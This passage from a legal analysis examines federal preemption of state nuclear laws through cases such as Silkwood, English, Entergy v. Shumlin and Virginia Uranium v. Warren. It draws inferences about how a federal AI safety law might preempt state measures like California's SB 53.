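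Almost any law can affect a nuclear plant's safety a little, so Blackmun had to say how large an effect was enough for preemption. Minimum wage and child labor laws, for example, change how an operator spends its money, and he had no doubt that they apply at nuclear plants. He therefore required a "direct and substantial effect" on decisions about radiological safety levels by those who build or operate nuclear facilities. This effect test adds to the purpose test, so a state law can pass one and still fail the other. Blackmun left open whether the purpose test was part of the holding in *Pacific Gas*, a doubt he had raised in 1983. The effect test remains in use, and the company dismantling New York's Indian Point plant invoked it in *Holtec International v. State of New York* (Karas, 2025).

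Liability for retaliation had some effect on safety decisions. If retaliation becomes more expensive, an employer has to deal with complaints in some other way, and it may decide to change its radiation practices. But it could also avoid liability by leaving the whistleblower alone and changing nothing in the laboratory. The claim in *Silkwood*, by contrast, made the company pay for the radiation injury itself. Blackmun thought such liability would affect safety decisions more directly and "far more substantially" than English's claim. It would therefore be "odd, if not irrational" to suppose that Congress had permitted Silkwood's suit but excluded English's.

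This comparison suggests that damages for radiation injuries would probably fall within the field if courts applied the effect test. Those damages survive because the Court found that Congress had accepted their regulatory effect. English's claim survived without such a finding because its effect was too weak to bring it into the field. Under a federal statute with no equivalent of Price-Anderson, a retaliation claim might therefore survive where a claim for physical injury would not.

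### Federal dose limits as the standard of care

Congress amended Price-Anderson in 1988, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The amendments created a "public liability action", a federal lawsuit for harm from a nuclear incident, which a defendant can move from state court to federal court. The law of the state where the incident occurred still supplies the rules for deciding the case, unless that law is "inconsistent with the provisions of" the main section of Price-Anderson. Congress also barred punitive damages against defendants whose liability the government would have to cover for that incident, which removed one of the results that Blackmun had called absurd.

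The 1988 amendments did not settle whose standard of care applies. A plaintiff alleging negligence must show that the defendant was less careful than the law requires. For radiation, that standard could be a federal dose limit or a jury's view of what was reasonable. Between 1991 and 2008, five federal appeals courts chose the dose limits, starting with the Third Circuit in the litigation over Three Mile Island. The law firm Arnold & Porter, which defends nuclear companies, quotes the rule in *Eighth Circuit Creates Circuit Split Under Price-Anderson Act* (2024) that federal regulations "must provide the sole measure of the defendants' duty". These courts reasoned that the federal government has exclusive authority over nuclear safety. They also worried, the firm explains in *Supreme Court Leaves Price-Anderson Act Split in Place* (2026), about juries deciding "permissible levels of radiation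 exposure" that federal experts had already set.

Under this rule, victims can still sue, but a plaintiff who cannot show that the defendant exceeded a federal limit will lose, even if a jury would have found the defendant careless. States can still award compensation, but they lose most of their power to decide when a company owes it. A court applying this rule would treat the instruction in Silkwood's trial, that federal standards did not bind the jury, as an error.

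In *Cook v. Rockwell International Corporation*, Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the Tenth Circuit, took a different view of the Act. The case concerned Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant near Denver. Gorsuch (2015) describes a 1989 FBI raid that uncovered years of mishandled radioactive waste. The plant's neighbors sued its operators, Dow and Rockwell, under Price-Anderson and Colorado nuisance law. They won roughly $177 million in compensatory and $200 million in punitive damages, plus $549 million in interest. In 2010, the companies got the judgment overturned by arguing that the jury instructions defined "nuclear incident" too broadly.

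The neighbors then dropped their claim that a nuclear incident had occurred and asked for judgment on the nuisance verdict alone. The companies replied that Price-Anderson bars all recovery under state law when a plaintiff alleges a nuclear incident and fails to prove one. Gorsuch thought it strange that Congress would guarantee payment for large harms and forbid it for smaller ones. He found nothing in the Act's text that did this, and he applied the presumption from *Rice* that federal law leaves traditional state powers in place. He also observed that Congress often assigns "before-the-fact regulation" to an agency while still allowing lawsuits after the harm, as it has for motor vehicles and medical devices.

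*Cook* did not directly contradict the five other circuits, because the court did not have to choose a standard of care for nuclear incidents. The neighbors were no longer trying to prove one, and Gorsuch held that the companies had also lost their preemption defense by failing to develop it in the first appeal. The Eighth Circuit did have to choose in *Mazzocchio v. Cotter Corporation*, and it relied on Gorsuch's reasoning. Two sisters alleged that radioactive waste around Coldwater Creek in St. Louis had caused their cancers, and the defendants responded that the sisters had not adequately alleged a violation of the federal dose limits. Judge Arnold (2024) held that state standards of care applied, because the 1988 amendments displace state law only if it is inconsistent with Price-Anderson's main section, and the defendants could point to nothing in that section about dose limits. He added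 that the NRC itself did not regard compliance with its rules as a safe harbor from state liability.

The Eighth Circuit had struck down Minnesota's discharge limits in 1971, but Arnold saw no contradiction with the new ruling. Minnesota had set its limits in advance, whereas the sisters wanted damages for harm they said had already happened. His reading fits the words of the 1988 amendments better than the other circuits' rule does. Their rule better protects uniform federal safety levels, but White had already held that Congress accepted some tension on that point. In April 2026 the federal government called the Eighth Circuit's ruling "erroneous", according to Mealey's *U.S. Says Now Is Not The Time For High Court Review* (2026), but advised the Supreme Court not to take the case yet. The Court declined to hear the case in May, so the standard of care still depends on where a victim sues.

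### A federal field that excluded damages: *Kurns* (2012)

In *Kurns v. Railroad Friction Products Corp.* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a federal field did exclude state damages claims. George Corson worked for a railroad from 1947 to 1974, installing brake shoes on locomotives and stripping insulation from their boilers. He later developed mesothelioma, a cancer associated with asbestos, and sued manufacturers under state law for defective design and failure to warn. The Court held that his claims were preempted because it had ruled in 1926 that the Locomotive Inspection Act reserved the design, construction and material of every part of a locomotive for federal regulation.

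After Corson's death, his representatives cited *Silkwood* to argue that federal law can occupy a field without barring claims for damages. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, answered that the 1926 decision made no exception for duties under state common law, which judges develop through cases. He relied on the same 1959 labor case that Kerr-McGee had quoted unsuccessfully. Three justices would have allowed the failure-to-warn claims. Justice Kagan joined the majority but doubted that the Court would decide the 1926 case the same way today, because it had inferred that federal law occupied an entire field from little more than a grant of authority to a federal agency.

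The argument that damages regulate conduct failed in the plutonium case but succeeded in the locomotive case, and the best explanation is the difference in evidence about what Congress had assumed. In *Silkwood*, White could rely on the history of Price-Anderson, which showed that Congress had planned for state lawsuits and declined to replace them. Corson's representatives could point to nothing comparable in the history of the Locomotive Inspection Act. Railroad workers also had a federal claim against their employers, whereas Congress gave radiation victims no federal claim when it passed the AEA.

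If Congress took over AI safety, state damages claims would therefore be safest under a law that assumed they would continue. Congress could write that assumption into a savings clause or, as it did for nuclear power, build an insurance scheme around state lawsuits. If it occupied the field without mentioning liability, developers could cite *Kurns* against anyone who sued them over a catastrophe. A savings clause would also need to address the standard of care, or courts might let victims sue but treat compliance with federal AI rules as a complete defense. These are inferences from the nuclear and railroad cases. Preserving damages claims would not save SB 53's main duties, which apply before any harm occurs, though its whistleblower rules have a closer precedent in *English*.

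## Proving a safety motive from the legislative record: Entergy v. Shumlin

Under the purpose test, a court has to decide why a state passed a law. In *Pacific Gas*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted California's stated economic purpose. Appeals courts looked harder at later laws from Utah, Washington and Vermont, and found that each state was trying to protect people from radiation. Utah and Washington had put most of the evidence of that purpose in the laws themselves, but Vermont's legislators had taken care not to, so the courts looked for it in recordings of committee meetings.

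### Laws that mentioned radiation openly

In May 1997 Private Fuel Storage, a consortium of utilities, leased land from the Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians, fifty miles from Salt Lake City. It planned to store spent fuel there until the federal government had a permanent repository. Between 1998 and 2001 Utah passed a series of statutes against the project. Judge Henry described them in the Tenth Circuit's *Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians v. Nielson* (2004). They banned storing high-level nuclear waste in Utah. If the NRC licensed a site anyway, the operator would also need a state license, for which it had to pay a $5 million application fee, post a cash bond of at least $2 billion and show that the site would not increase illness or deaths. Counties had to either ban the waste or adopt a land use plan that would "guarantee the health and safety of the citizens of the state". They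 also could not provide a storage site with police, fire protection or water.

Utah argued that local governments had always controlled such services, and that nobody had shown that withholding them would cost the consortium more. Henry agreed that the record did not reveal the extra cost but thought this did not matter, because the ban on services applied only to nuclear waste companies and Utah had imposed it for safety reasons. He inferred the purpose of the county rules from their references to health. He added that Utah, unlike California in *Pacific Gas*, had offered no evidence of a non-safety reason for letting counties ban the waste. In effect, if a law's text indicated a safety purpose, the state would lose unless it supplied another reason.

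Other provisions gave the governor and legislature a say over railroad crossings and gave the state control of the only road to the site. Henry relied on politicians' statements about these. The sponsor had described the provisions as a "moat" around the site, and the governor had said they would help protect citizens' health and safety from the waste. Utah did not contest this evidence, but it preferred the objective approach the Tenth Circuit had once taken to a county's hazardous waste ordinance. Henry replied that the Supreme Court's nuclear cases required him to consider purpose as well as effect.

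The Washington case concerned Hanford, a federal site that made plutonium for the military in the Second World War. It stores more than 53 million gallons of waste that mixes radioactive and other hazardous materials. In November 2004 the state's voters passed the Cleanup Priority Act, an initiative meant to keep new waste out of Hanford until the old waste was cleaned up. McKeown (2008), in *United States v. Manning*, found the Act's purpose "abundantly clear from the text". The policy section included a warning about accidents releasing radiation and a promise to protect residents from substances that cause cancer, "including radionuclides". The operative sections matched that purpose. One, for example, required the state to refuse a permit if a site had released radionuclides.

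Washington was entitled to regulate the nonradioactive part of the waste, as the Act did, but the Act was still void because "a key purpose" was to regulate the radioactive part for health and safety reasons. A clause in the Act required officials to regulate mixed waste as far as federal law allowed. McKeown would not use it to save the valid parts because that would have meant rewriting most of the statute, which she compared to "unscrambling the egg". The Act also failed the effect test. Hanford was the only federal site that could take other sites' low-level mixed waste for disposal, so closing it to them would have disrupted the federal government's nationwide plans.

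### How the fate of Vermont Yankee came to depend on the legislature

Vermont Yankee opened in 1972 with a federal license that would expire on March 21, 2012. It also needed a certificate from the Vermont Public Service Board, the state's utility regulator. The Board approved the plant's sale to Entergy in 2002. Anyone who lost before the Board could appeal to the Vermont Supreme Court.

Two acts then gave the legislature the final decision on whether the plant would keep operating. Under Act 74, passed in 2005, Entergy could not store spent fuel produced after March 21, 2012, without the legislature's approval. Since Entergy had nowhere else to put the fuel, a refusal would have closed the plant. Act 160, passed in 2006, made all operation after that date depend on the legislature's approval. A Senate committee began hearings on the bill within days of Entergy's application to the NRC to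 operate for another twenty years. The legislature could close the plant by taking no action, and no court could review that.

In January 2010 Entergy disclosed that the plant was leaking tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The NRC concluded that the leak had not affected public health. The Vermont Senate was considering a bill to let the plant run until 2032, and the bill failed. The NRC renewed the federal license on March 21, 2011, and Entergy sued the next month. After a trial, District Judge Murtha ruled for the company two months before the state certificate was due to expire.

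### Testing Vermont's reasons against the electricity market

Judge Droney wrote the Second Circuit's majority opinion in *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* (2013). He began with the text of Act 160, which named purposes that a state may pursue, such as assessing the need for power and finding more cost-effective alternatives. Vermont wanted the court to apply something like rational basis review, a lenient standard under which a law survives if it could reasonably serve a legitimate aim. Droney refused because *Pacific Gas* had barred state laws based on a judgment that nuclear power is not safe enough, and he thought such a lenient standard would prevent courts from detecting them. He instead asked whether closing the plant would actually achieve Vermont's stated goals.

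The electricity business had changed since 1983, when utilities typically generated their own power and sold it to local customers, who had no other supplier. If nuclear waste made a California reactor more expensive to run, Californians paid for it. But Vermont Yankee had become a merchant generator, a plant that sells its power on the open wholesale market. It provided about a third of Vermont's electricity, and the state's utilities bought the rest elsewhere.

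This undermined Vermont's first argument, that closing the plant would make room for renewable energy. The state could order its utilities to buy renewable power, including from other states. In 2011 the Board had even let them buy power from Seabrook, a nuclear plant in New Hampshire. The cost argument also failed, because the utilities were already free to choose a cheaper supplier. The Board had predicted in 2006 that replacing Vermont Yankee's power would probably cost more.

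Vermont also feared that it would have to pay for dismantling the plant if Entergy became insolvent. Droney answered that the NRC had required operators since 1988 to set money aside for this. This is his weakest answer because, as he noted, operators may not spend that money on storing spent fuel. With no national repository in prospect, a state could reasonably worry about who would pay for decades of storage. Carney (2013), concurring reluctantly, pointed out that only Vermonters would face the financial consequences if Entergy's provisions for insolvency proved inadequate. Droney wrote that a state might still have economic reasons to regulate a merchant generator, but that Vermont's were implausible given what Act 160 actually did.

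### "Another word for safety"

Vermont argued that the court should not use the legislative record, since *Pacific Gas* had called inquiry into motive "often an unsatisfactory venture". Droney replied that the Supreme Court had itself relied on a California committee report, and that in *English* it had described the federal field partly by "the motivation behind the state law". Vermont also argued that its record was too incomplete to be useful, because its part-time legislature writes no formal committee reports and the recordings of hearings often do not identify the speaker. Droney did not accept that poor record-keeping could protect a law from scrutiny, and noted that Judge Murtha had gone through many hours of tape.

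The best-known remark comes from the Senate Finance Committee's first hearings on Act 160. The committee's chair learned, while discussing *Pacific Gas* with the chairman of the Board, that the state could not regulate on grounds of radiological safety, and said, "Okay, let's find another word for safety." One legislator assured a witness that "we carefully don't use that word here". Another member worried that federal authorities would overturn the committee's work because it was based on safety, and added, "That's all it's going to be based on."

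The record of Act 74 was similar. A representative praised the committee because its findings had been "emasculated and sanitized" and the bill no longer mentioned high-level nuclear waste. Some of the safety rules had moved into a separate agreement between Entergy and the state, which the act required Entergy to follow. The agreement covered matters such as the spacing of waste casks and radiation monitoring, and it also waived Entergy's right to argue preemption. A state official had testified that anything touching on radiological safety was better placed in the agreement than in the bill.

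A few remarks about safety would have proved little, because legislators can hardly debate a nuclear plant without mentioning it. But Droney found these remarks remarkably consistent. They came from the people responsible for drafting and passing the acts, and he stressed that they were not "isolated comments by a few legislators". They also showed an effort to "obfuscate the record" so that the acts would survive a preemption challenge.

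This last kind of evidence is easy to misread, because a legislature that asks its lawyers what federal law allows and then gives up the idea of regulating safety has done nothing wrong. Vermont's legislators, however, appeared to have kept the aim of regulating safety and changed only their wording. Other facts supported that reading, including the timing of the hearings, the safety rules in the side agreement and the transfer of the decision to a body whose inaction no court could review.

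Droney placed the burden of proof on Entergy, as the party claiming preemption. He rejected Judge Murtha's approach, taken from equal protection and free speech cases, of shifting part of that burden to the state. Droney's rule is in principle more favorable to states than *Skull Valley*, but Vermont's failure to give a plausible reason still counted heavily against it.

The court looked for the "primary purpose" of each act, which is harder for a challenger to prove than the "key purpose" that was enough in *Manning*. But Droney admitted that *Pacific Gas* did not explain how to weigh permissible motives against impermissible ones. He did not have to decide how, because Vermont's record met "any conceivable standard". The result would be much less predictable if a record had substantial evidence on both sides.

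The debates on the failed 2010 bill and on Act 189, a 2008 law that ordered inspections of the plant, contained further remarks about safety. At one hearing on Act 189, an official handed out a paper titled "Everything You Wanted to Ask About Preemption But Shouldn't". Droney mentioned this material but did not need it, and he did not base his decision on it, partly because later debates are poor evidence of why a legislature passed an earlier law.

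### What fell and what was left

The court held that field preemption invalidated all of Act 160 and the two provisions of Act 74 that restricted the storage of spent fuel after March 2012. Courts often prefer to wait and see how a state applies a law, but Droney saw no point in waiting here because a court would have no later chance to review the legislature's silence. Act 189 was no longer in dispute because the inspections had already taken place.

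Entergy's other claims concerned the price of electricity. It alleged that Vermont would let the plant keep running only if Entergy sold power to the state's utilities at a discount. Judge Murtha had found that this violated the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits states' power to burden or discriminate against interstate trade. The Second Circuit reversed that ruling because Entergy and the utilities had not signed a new contract whose effects on other states the court could assess. Both courts considered Entergy's claim under the Federal Power Act, which gives a federal commission oversight of wholesale electricity prices, to be premature. Entergy's victory therefore depended entirely on the legislature's safety motive.

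Vermont Yankee still needed a new certificate from the Board, which had finished its hearings and expected to decide within months. Sandra Levine, an attorney at the Conservation Law Foundation, said in Vermont Public's *Court Rules Against State in Vt. Yankee Federal Preemption Case* (2013) that the state still had a role in questions of power supply, economics and the plant owners' trustworthiness.

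### Objections to searching for a motive

One objection, which Justice White had raised himself in *Pacific Gas*, is that legislators can vote for the same law for different reasons. Droney conceded that many of Vermont's legislators probably had legitimate concerns too, but replied that a court need not find a law's only purpose, since there probably is no such thing. That partly answers the objection, but a committee chair's remarks still cannot show why everyone else voted for Act 160. The inference is convincing mainly because Droney had already found that the stated purposes did not explain the act. The same remarks would be much weaker evidence against a law whose stated purpose fits what it does.

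Carney objected mainly that the court gave decisive weight to motive and ignored impact. Much as Justice Blackmun had in 1983, she distinguished state laws that impose safety requirements, such as a particular type of backup generator, from those that decide whether a plant should keep running when its license ends. She agreed that the cask rules in the side agreement were void, but doubted that Congress had meant to stop states from deciding that a plant should not keep running. She warned that judging such decisions by their motive gives states an "irresistible incentive" to hide their safety concerns.

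Vermont's experience suggests that safety motives are hard to hide. Utah and Washington lost because they were open about safety, and Vermont lost partly because it tried to conceal its motive and left a record of the attempt. SB 53's supporters had no occupied federal field to avoid, so its record is probably closer to Utah's than to Vermont's. It is unclear whether a court would give that record weight. A JD Supra commentary written a week after the decision suggested that its impact was probably limited to nuclear power because *Pacific Gas* controlled the case.

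Vermont might also have re-enacted Act 160 after more disciplined hearings. The opinion contains no rule against this, and in *Pacific Gas* the Supreme Court had refused to hold the motives behind related measures against California's moratorium. But a cleaner record alone would probably not have been enough, because Vermont's reasons would have been just as implausible in the same electricity market. A court might also have been suspicious of a quick re-enactment by the same legislators. No court has had to decide such a case since *Shumlin*.

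Droney cited a 1992 Supreme Court decision, *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association*, to answer the argument that courts should not examine a legislature's motive. The Court reasoned that if courts had to accept a state's professed purpose, legislatures could "nullify nearly all unwanted federal legislation by simply publishing a legislative committee ..." that mentioned some other interest. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supported Entergy, had argued much the same. According to its *Case Updates*, the Chamber warned in its brief that a legislature could otherwise escape the Supremacy Clause by using "magic words".

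This is a good answer to Vermont, which wanted the court to defer to the purposes written into its acts. It is less effective against Carney. To guard against false statements of purpose, the Court in *Gade* looked at a law's effects as well as its professed purpose, and Carney wanted courts to give effects more attention. If courts took her approach, a state would gain little by misstating its purpose, because a law that set safety standards for a reactor would be void whatever purpose the state gave. But a state could then openly refuse to let a plant continue because it feared radiation, which is hard to reconcile with White's statement that a moratorium "grounded in safety concerns" is void. Carney thought that statement deserved reconsideration, but that only the Supreme Court was free to reconsider it.

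## Regulated activity before motive: Virginia Uranium v. Warren

Utah, Washington and Vermont lost because courts found that each had acted to protect people from radiation. In Virginia Uranium v. Warren (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court had to assume that Virginia had the same motive. But Virginia had banned only uranium mining, which federal law leaves to the states on private land. Six justices upheld the ban without examining the state's motive, though they disagreed about when courts may do so.

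### The deposit at Coles Hill

The largest known uranium deposit in the United States lies under Coles Hill, in Pittsylvania County, Virginia. Justice Ginsburg recounts its history in her opinion in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), available on FindLaw. After the deposit was discovered in the late 1970s, the state legislature ordered a study of how uranium mining and milling would affect health and the environment. In 1982 it allowed exploration but banned mining for a year, and in 1983 it extended the ban until the state had a permit program for uranium mines. Virginia never created one. The price of uranium fell sharply in the 1980s but rose again in 2007. The deposit's owners then formed Virginia Uranium to develop it, according to Hogan-Freemole's *An Odd Way to Read a Preemption Statute*. A 2012 attempt to lift the ban failed in the legislature, and the company sued in 2015.

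Miners first dig uranium ore out of the ground. A mill then grinds the ore and extracts the uranium with chemicals, a process that can require thousands of pounds of ore for one pound of uranium. The tailings, a sandy waste that is radioactive and contains toxic metals, must then be stored. Mills are usually within 30 miles of the mine. The NRC regulates the safety of milling and tailings, but under the AEA its authority over uranium begins only after "removal from its place of deposit in nature".

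The company accepted that a state may regulate the safety of mining. It argued that Virginia had actually banned mining because it disagreed with the NRC about how to make milling and tailings safe. Virginia accepted this account of its motive as true for the purpose of asking the district court to dismiss the case. It denied having admitted anything, but the justices had to decide the case on that assumption.

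The district court and the Fourth Circuit both ruled for Virginia because mining was outside the NRC's control. The Tenth Circuit had held in *Skull Valley* that state laws grounded in nuclear safety are preempted, and the Supreme Court took the case to resolve the disagreement. The federal government supported the company.

### Gorsuch: federal control begins at the mill

Justice Gorsuch wrote the lead opinion, which Justices Thomas and Kavanaugh joined. He found that the AEA gives the NRC power over nearly every other stage of the nuclear fuel cycle but lets it regulate mining only on federal land. The federal government can control a mine on private land by buying the land or taking it by eminent domain. Gorsuch concluded that Congress had thought about private mining and left it to the states.

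The company argued that the savings clause in section 274(k) bars state laws on any subject if their purpose is to protect against radiation. Gorsuch called it a "non-preemption clause" and replied that it concerns only the activities that section 274 discusses, such as building nuclear plants. He calculated that a court would have to delete thirteen words and add two to get the company's meaning. The company's reading would also have left no one to regulate the radiation hazards of private mines, since the NRC has no authority over them.

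*Pacific Gas* was harder to distinguish. Gorsuch reasoned that plant construction is a core activity that section 274(c) reserves to the NRC, so courts may examine the purpose of a state law about construction. He admitted that this explanation has a "wrinkle". Justice White had said that California's moratorium governed whether to build plants, while the NRC controls how they are built. If that is right, section 274(k) did not authorize White's inquiry into purpose. Gorsuch guessed that the Court had made the inquiry because the moratorium came "too close" to a core federal power. He saw no reason to do the same for mining, but conceded that on the nuclear precedents alone the case "might be a close one". A general argument against judging state laws by their motives removed his doubts.

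### Ginsburg: the same result without the general argument

Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, agreed with most of Gorsuch's reading of the statute. Since Congress had left private mining unregulated, she saw no basis for preempting Virginia's ban, whatever the state's motive. But she thought Gorsuch's discussion of legislative motive went far beyond what the case required, and she refused to join it.

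Under Ginsburg's opinion, a state law enters the nuclear field only if it regulates an activity that requires a federal license and the state acted out of concern about that activity's radiation risks. Mining on private land requires no such license, so Virginia's motive did not matter. She thought White had been right to ask about purpose in *Pacific Gas* because California's law addressed the construction of nuclear plants. This account is simpler than Gorsuch's, but the difficulty remains, because White had stressed that California's moratorium did not regulate construction.

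She also observed that in this line of cases the Court had never struck down a state law because of its purpose. The states won in *Pacific Gas*, *Silkwood* and *English*, according to the official summary in Justia's *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019).

### Roberts: controlling one activity through another

Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Breyer and Alito, complained that Gorsuch had defeated "an argument that no one made". Everyone agreed that states may regulate the safety of mining but not the radiation hazards of milling and tailings. The dispute was whether a state may ban mining to control those hazards.

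Roberts thought *Pacific Gas* had already answered that. California had also used a power that belonged to the states, and White had still said that the moratorium would be void if it rested on safety concerns. The moratorium survived because California gave an economic reason, whereas Virginia had so far given no reason apart from safety. In his dissent, Roberts would have let the lawsuit continue rather than declare the ban void, and he acknowledged that Virginia might well be able to prove another purpose. Hogan-Freemole describes a brief that gave some support for one. In it, local legislators and business groups explained that the region had chosen to build its economy on farming, tourism and motorsports, and feared the booms and busts of uranium mining.

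Roberts worried mainly about evasion, because states have many ordinary powers they could use against a nuclear site whose federal safety rules they distrust. Utah had already denied police and fire services to a waste site and removed the limited liability of stockholders in companies that ran such sites. Roberts pointed out that neither of the other opinions explained what would happen to laws like these.

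Both sides argued over *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had regulated how slaughterhouses treat pigs that cannot walk and had banned the sale of meat from such pigs. A federal statute expressly barred states from adding requirements for slaughterhouses, but usually left meat sales to them. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the sales ban too, because otherwise a state could impose any slaughterhouse rule by banning the sale of meat produced any other way. Roberts saw Virginia's ban as the same maneuver. Ginsburg answered that the AEA has no such express clause and that Virginia had set no standards for mills. A mill in Virginia could still process ore from North Carolina. She compared the ban to state laws against slaughtering horses, which appeals courts had upheld because they keep the animals from ever reaching a slaughterhouse.

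Rassenfoss (2020), in *Unstable Elements*, doubts this comparison, since a law that prevents a federally regulated activity seems to affect it at least as much as one that changes how people carry it out. The criticism is fair, but any decision about mining affects how much milling occurs, so under Roberts's rule a state's power over mining would often depend on its motives. Congress gave no sign of wanting that. Roberts is more persuasive about precedent, because his account of *Pacific Gas* doesn't require guessing what the Court was really thinking.

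### Testing the objections to motive

*Brief of Preemption Law Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Respondents* (Ho, Taranto and Qin, 2018), written on behalf of five law professors supporting Virginia, argued that a test based on legislators' motives would be unique in preemption law. Many of Gorsuch's objections also appear in the brief, and some of his questions match the professors' almost word for word.

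Gorsuch made the same point when he wrote that field preemption generally depends on "what the State did, not why it did it". He cited *Arizona v. United States*. The professors' brief adds *Kurns*, the locomotive case, and the 1971 bankruptcy decision that White had cited in *Pacific Gas*. In that decision, the Court stopped upholding state laws that interfered with federal bankruptcy law just because the states had passed them for another purpose, such as road safety. These cases show that a good motive doesn't protect a state law that intrudes on a federal field. They are much less helpful on whether a bad motive can preempt a law that would otherwise fall outside the field, and Roberts noted that the text of section 274(k) refers to purposes. The objection is more useful against extending the purpose test to other statutes. If Congress occupied the field of AI safety without similar wording,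 the objection would be a good argument against making preemption of SB 53 depend on why California passed it.

Another objection was that legislators would stop debating openly and resort to "secrecy and subterfuge". Vermont's hearings support this concern. Ho and colleagues add that a legislator with proper reasons for a bill cannot control what colleagues say about it. The activity-first rule largely solves this problem, because a state that regulates an activity outside federal control has no reason to hide its motive. Virginia's lawyer told the Court that the ban would survive even if its text announced a disagreement with the NRC over safety, and Roberts thought this was what was wrong with the rule.

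Gorsuch also imagined federal courts ordering depositions of legislators and governors, and perhaps allowing their cross-examination at trial. Justice Sotomayor had asked at oral argument whether the company's approach would "require deposing every single legislative member". This is Gorsuch's weakest objection. The company proposed to use the statute's text and legislative history, and the courts in the Utah, Washington and Vermont cases relied on texts, public statements and recordings. A judge could limit the evidence to such materials and still examine the legislature's motive.

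The complaint that one of two identical laws could be preempted and the other upheld is harder to answer, because any test that depends on purpose can have this result. Ho and colleagues give the example of two states that subsidize wind power. In one, some legislators hope the subsidy will reduce nuclear power and the danger from radiation, while in the other nobody mentions this. Under the company's theory, only the second subsidy would escape preemption. A purpose test could reach this far if it applied to every state law. The example is less troubling if courts consider purpose only when a law regulates a federally controlled activity, which a wind subsidy does not.

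Gorsuch then asked how a court could attribute a purpose to a whole legislature. A legislator might have had an improper reason that made no difference to her vote, and nobody knows how many members must share such a reason before it counts as the state's. These difficulties are real, but judges face similar ones when they look for the purpose of a federal statute. Justice Breyer made this point at the argument when he remarked, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, that every judge, "including Justice Scalia", sometimes looks at a statute's purpose. The comparison probably would not have persuaded Gorsuch, who was also skeptical of searching for purposes that Congress had not written into the AEA. To handle mixed motives, the company suggested that if a challenger showed that the forbidden purpose had been a motivating factor, the state would have to show that it would have passed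 the law anyway. Judge Droney had refused to shift the burden this way in *Shumlin*.

His last practical objection was that state legislative records are often incomplete. Virginia had passed its ban more than 35 years earlier, so the record would have been hard to interpret. But this is mainly a problem for challengers, who have to prove preemption and would usually lose if the record were thin.

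Ho and colleagues offered the Court two fallback positions in case it thought purpose mattered. One was to look for an "objective" purpose in a law's text, its effects and other public signs, without asking what individual legislators were thinking. They argued that *Pacific Gas* had looked only for this kind of purpose. That reading is plausible, since White relied on the moratorium's terms and a committee report and declined to look for a "true motive". An objective test would answer most of Gorsuch's practical objections.

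Their other fallback was to uphold a law unless the evidence showed that safety was the state's only reason for it. This test would be much more generous to states than *Shumlin*. Act 160 might have survived it, since Droney conceded that many of Vermont's legislators probably also had legitimate concerns. The test would also leave little of the purpose inquiry, since a legislature can nearly always find a reason other than safety. The federal government's stricter version required that other reason to be plausible and supported by the law's history.

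### What commanded a majority

No opinion had five votes, so the ruling's authority comes from the reasoning that the six justices in the majority shared. All six concluded that a state law regulating an activity outside federal control falls outside the preempted nuclear field, whatever its motive. This holds even if the law makes a federally regulated activity much less likely. A court therefore has to identify the activity a state regulates before it can ask why the state regulates it. By the same reasoning, if Congress reserved only some AI activities to the federal government, a state could regulate the others for safety, although this is an inference from a case about one statute.

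A different group of six justices, Ginsburg's and Roberts's blocs, left the purpose test in place for federally regulated activities. Even Gorsuch wrote that courts may scrutinize the purposes of state laws on the activities that section 274 discusses. His broader argument against judging motives got only three votes, including his own.

Gorsuch also failed to get a majority for his view of conflict preemption. The company had argued that the ban obstructed Congress's goal of developing nuclear power, and he replied that courts should not enforce goals that Congress never put into law. The Washington Legal Foundation (2019) saw this reasoning as a sign of growing support for Thomas, who had long opposed preemption based on a federal law's "purposes and objectives". Ginsburg rejected the company's argument under existing doctrine, reasoning that federal law had struck no balance between safety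 and development for private mines and that the government could acquire Coles Hill if it wanted the uranium.

Commentators read the split differently. Hogan-Freemole concludes that all three opinions preserve purpose as part of the test for federally regulated activities, and says Gorsuch's passage on motive has "questionable precedential value". Rassenfoss counts only six justices as willing to examine purpose and expects the other three to avoid it. Gorsuch's wording supports Hogan-Freemole's reading, but his evident dislike of the inquiry makes Rassenfoss's expectation understandable. Rassenfoss also sees the decision as an opening for states to regulate more boldly, but she treats the case mainly as one about obstacles to federal aims. The company's primary argument was that Virginia had entered an occupied field.

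The justices did not divide along the usual ideological lines. Reason's *Gorsuch, Thomas, and Kavanaugh Clash With Roberts and Alito Over Federal Preemption* notes that Roberts and Alito had also disagreed with Thomas in 2009, over whether federal approval of a drug's label blocked a state lawsuit. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *Opinion Analysis*, the law professor Emily Hammond expected further disputes over legislative purpose as the Court's membership changed. Justice Amy Coney Barrett has since replaced Ginsburg, who died in 2020, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson has replaced Breyer, who retired in 2022. Counts of the justices' views from 2019 are therefore out of date, but lower courts must still follow *Pacific Gas*.

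### What happens to the Vermont and Utah cases

The result in *Shumlin* can stand under the activity-first rule. Act 160 let the legislature stop a reactor from operating, which is a core activity under section 274(c). Act 74 restricted the storage of spent fuel at the plant, which the NRC also regulates. A court could therefore still ask why Vermont had passed both acts. Roberts cited *Shumlin* with approval, and neither of the other opinions rejected it.

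Vermont could use Gorsuch's opinion to argue that it had decided only whether the plant should run, not how. But that argument would have to overcome *Pacific Gas*, where the Court examined California's purpose even though the moratorium concerned plants not yet built. Vermont Yankee was already running under a federal license, so closing it came closer to the NRC's core powers. Rassenfoss at first calls *Shumlin* much less tenable after 2019, but she reaches a similar conclusion. She expects most courts to apply the purpose test to such a law, with the outcome depending on the evidence.

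Utah's laws are harder to classify. Rassenfoss thinks the rules requiring counties to plan for the safety of a waste site would still be preempted, because they dealt directly with the safety of a federally licensed activity. She is less sure about the law on stockholders' liability, since the AEA does not generally govern corporate status, and thinks a court might now uphold it. A court could uphold or strike down the road provisions, depending on how it describes the activity they regulate. A law about a road is outside federal control if the activity is road management, but perhaps not if the road leads only to a nuclear waste site and the state took it over to keep the waste out. Gorsuch and Ginsburg did not need to choose between such descriptions, because everyone agreed that Virginia had regulated mining.

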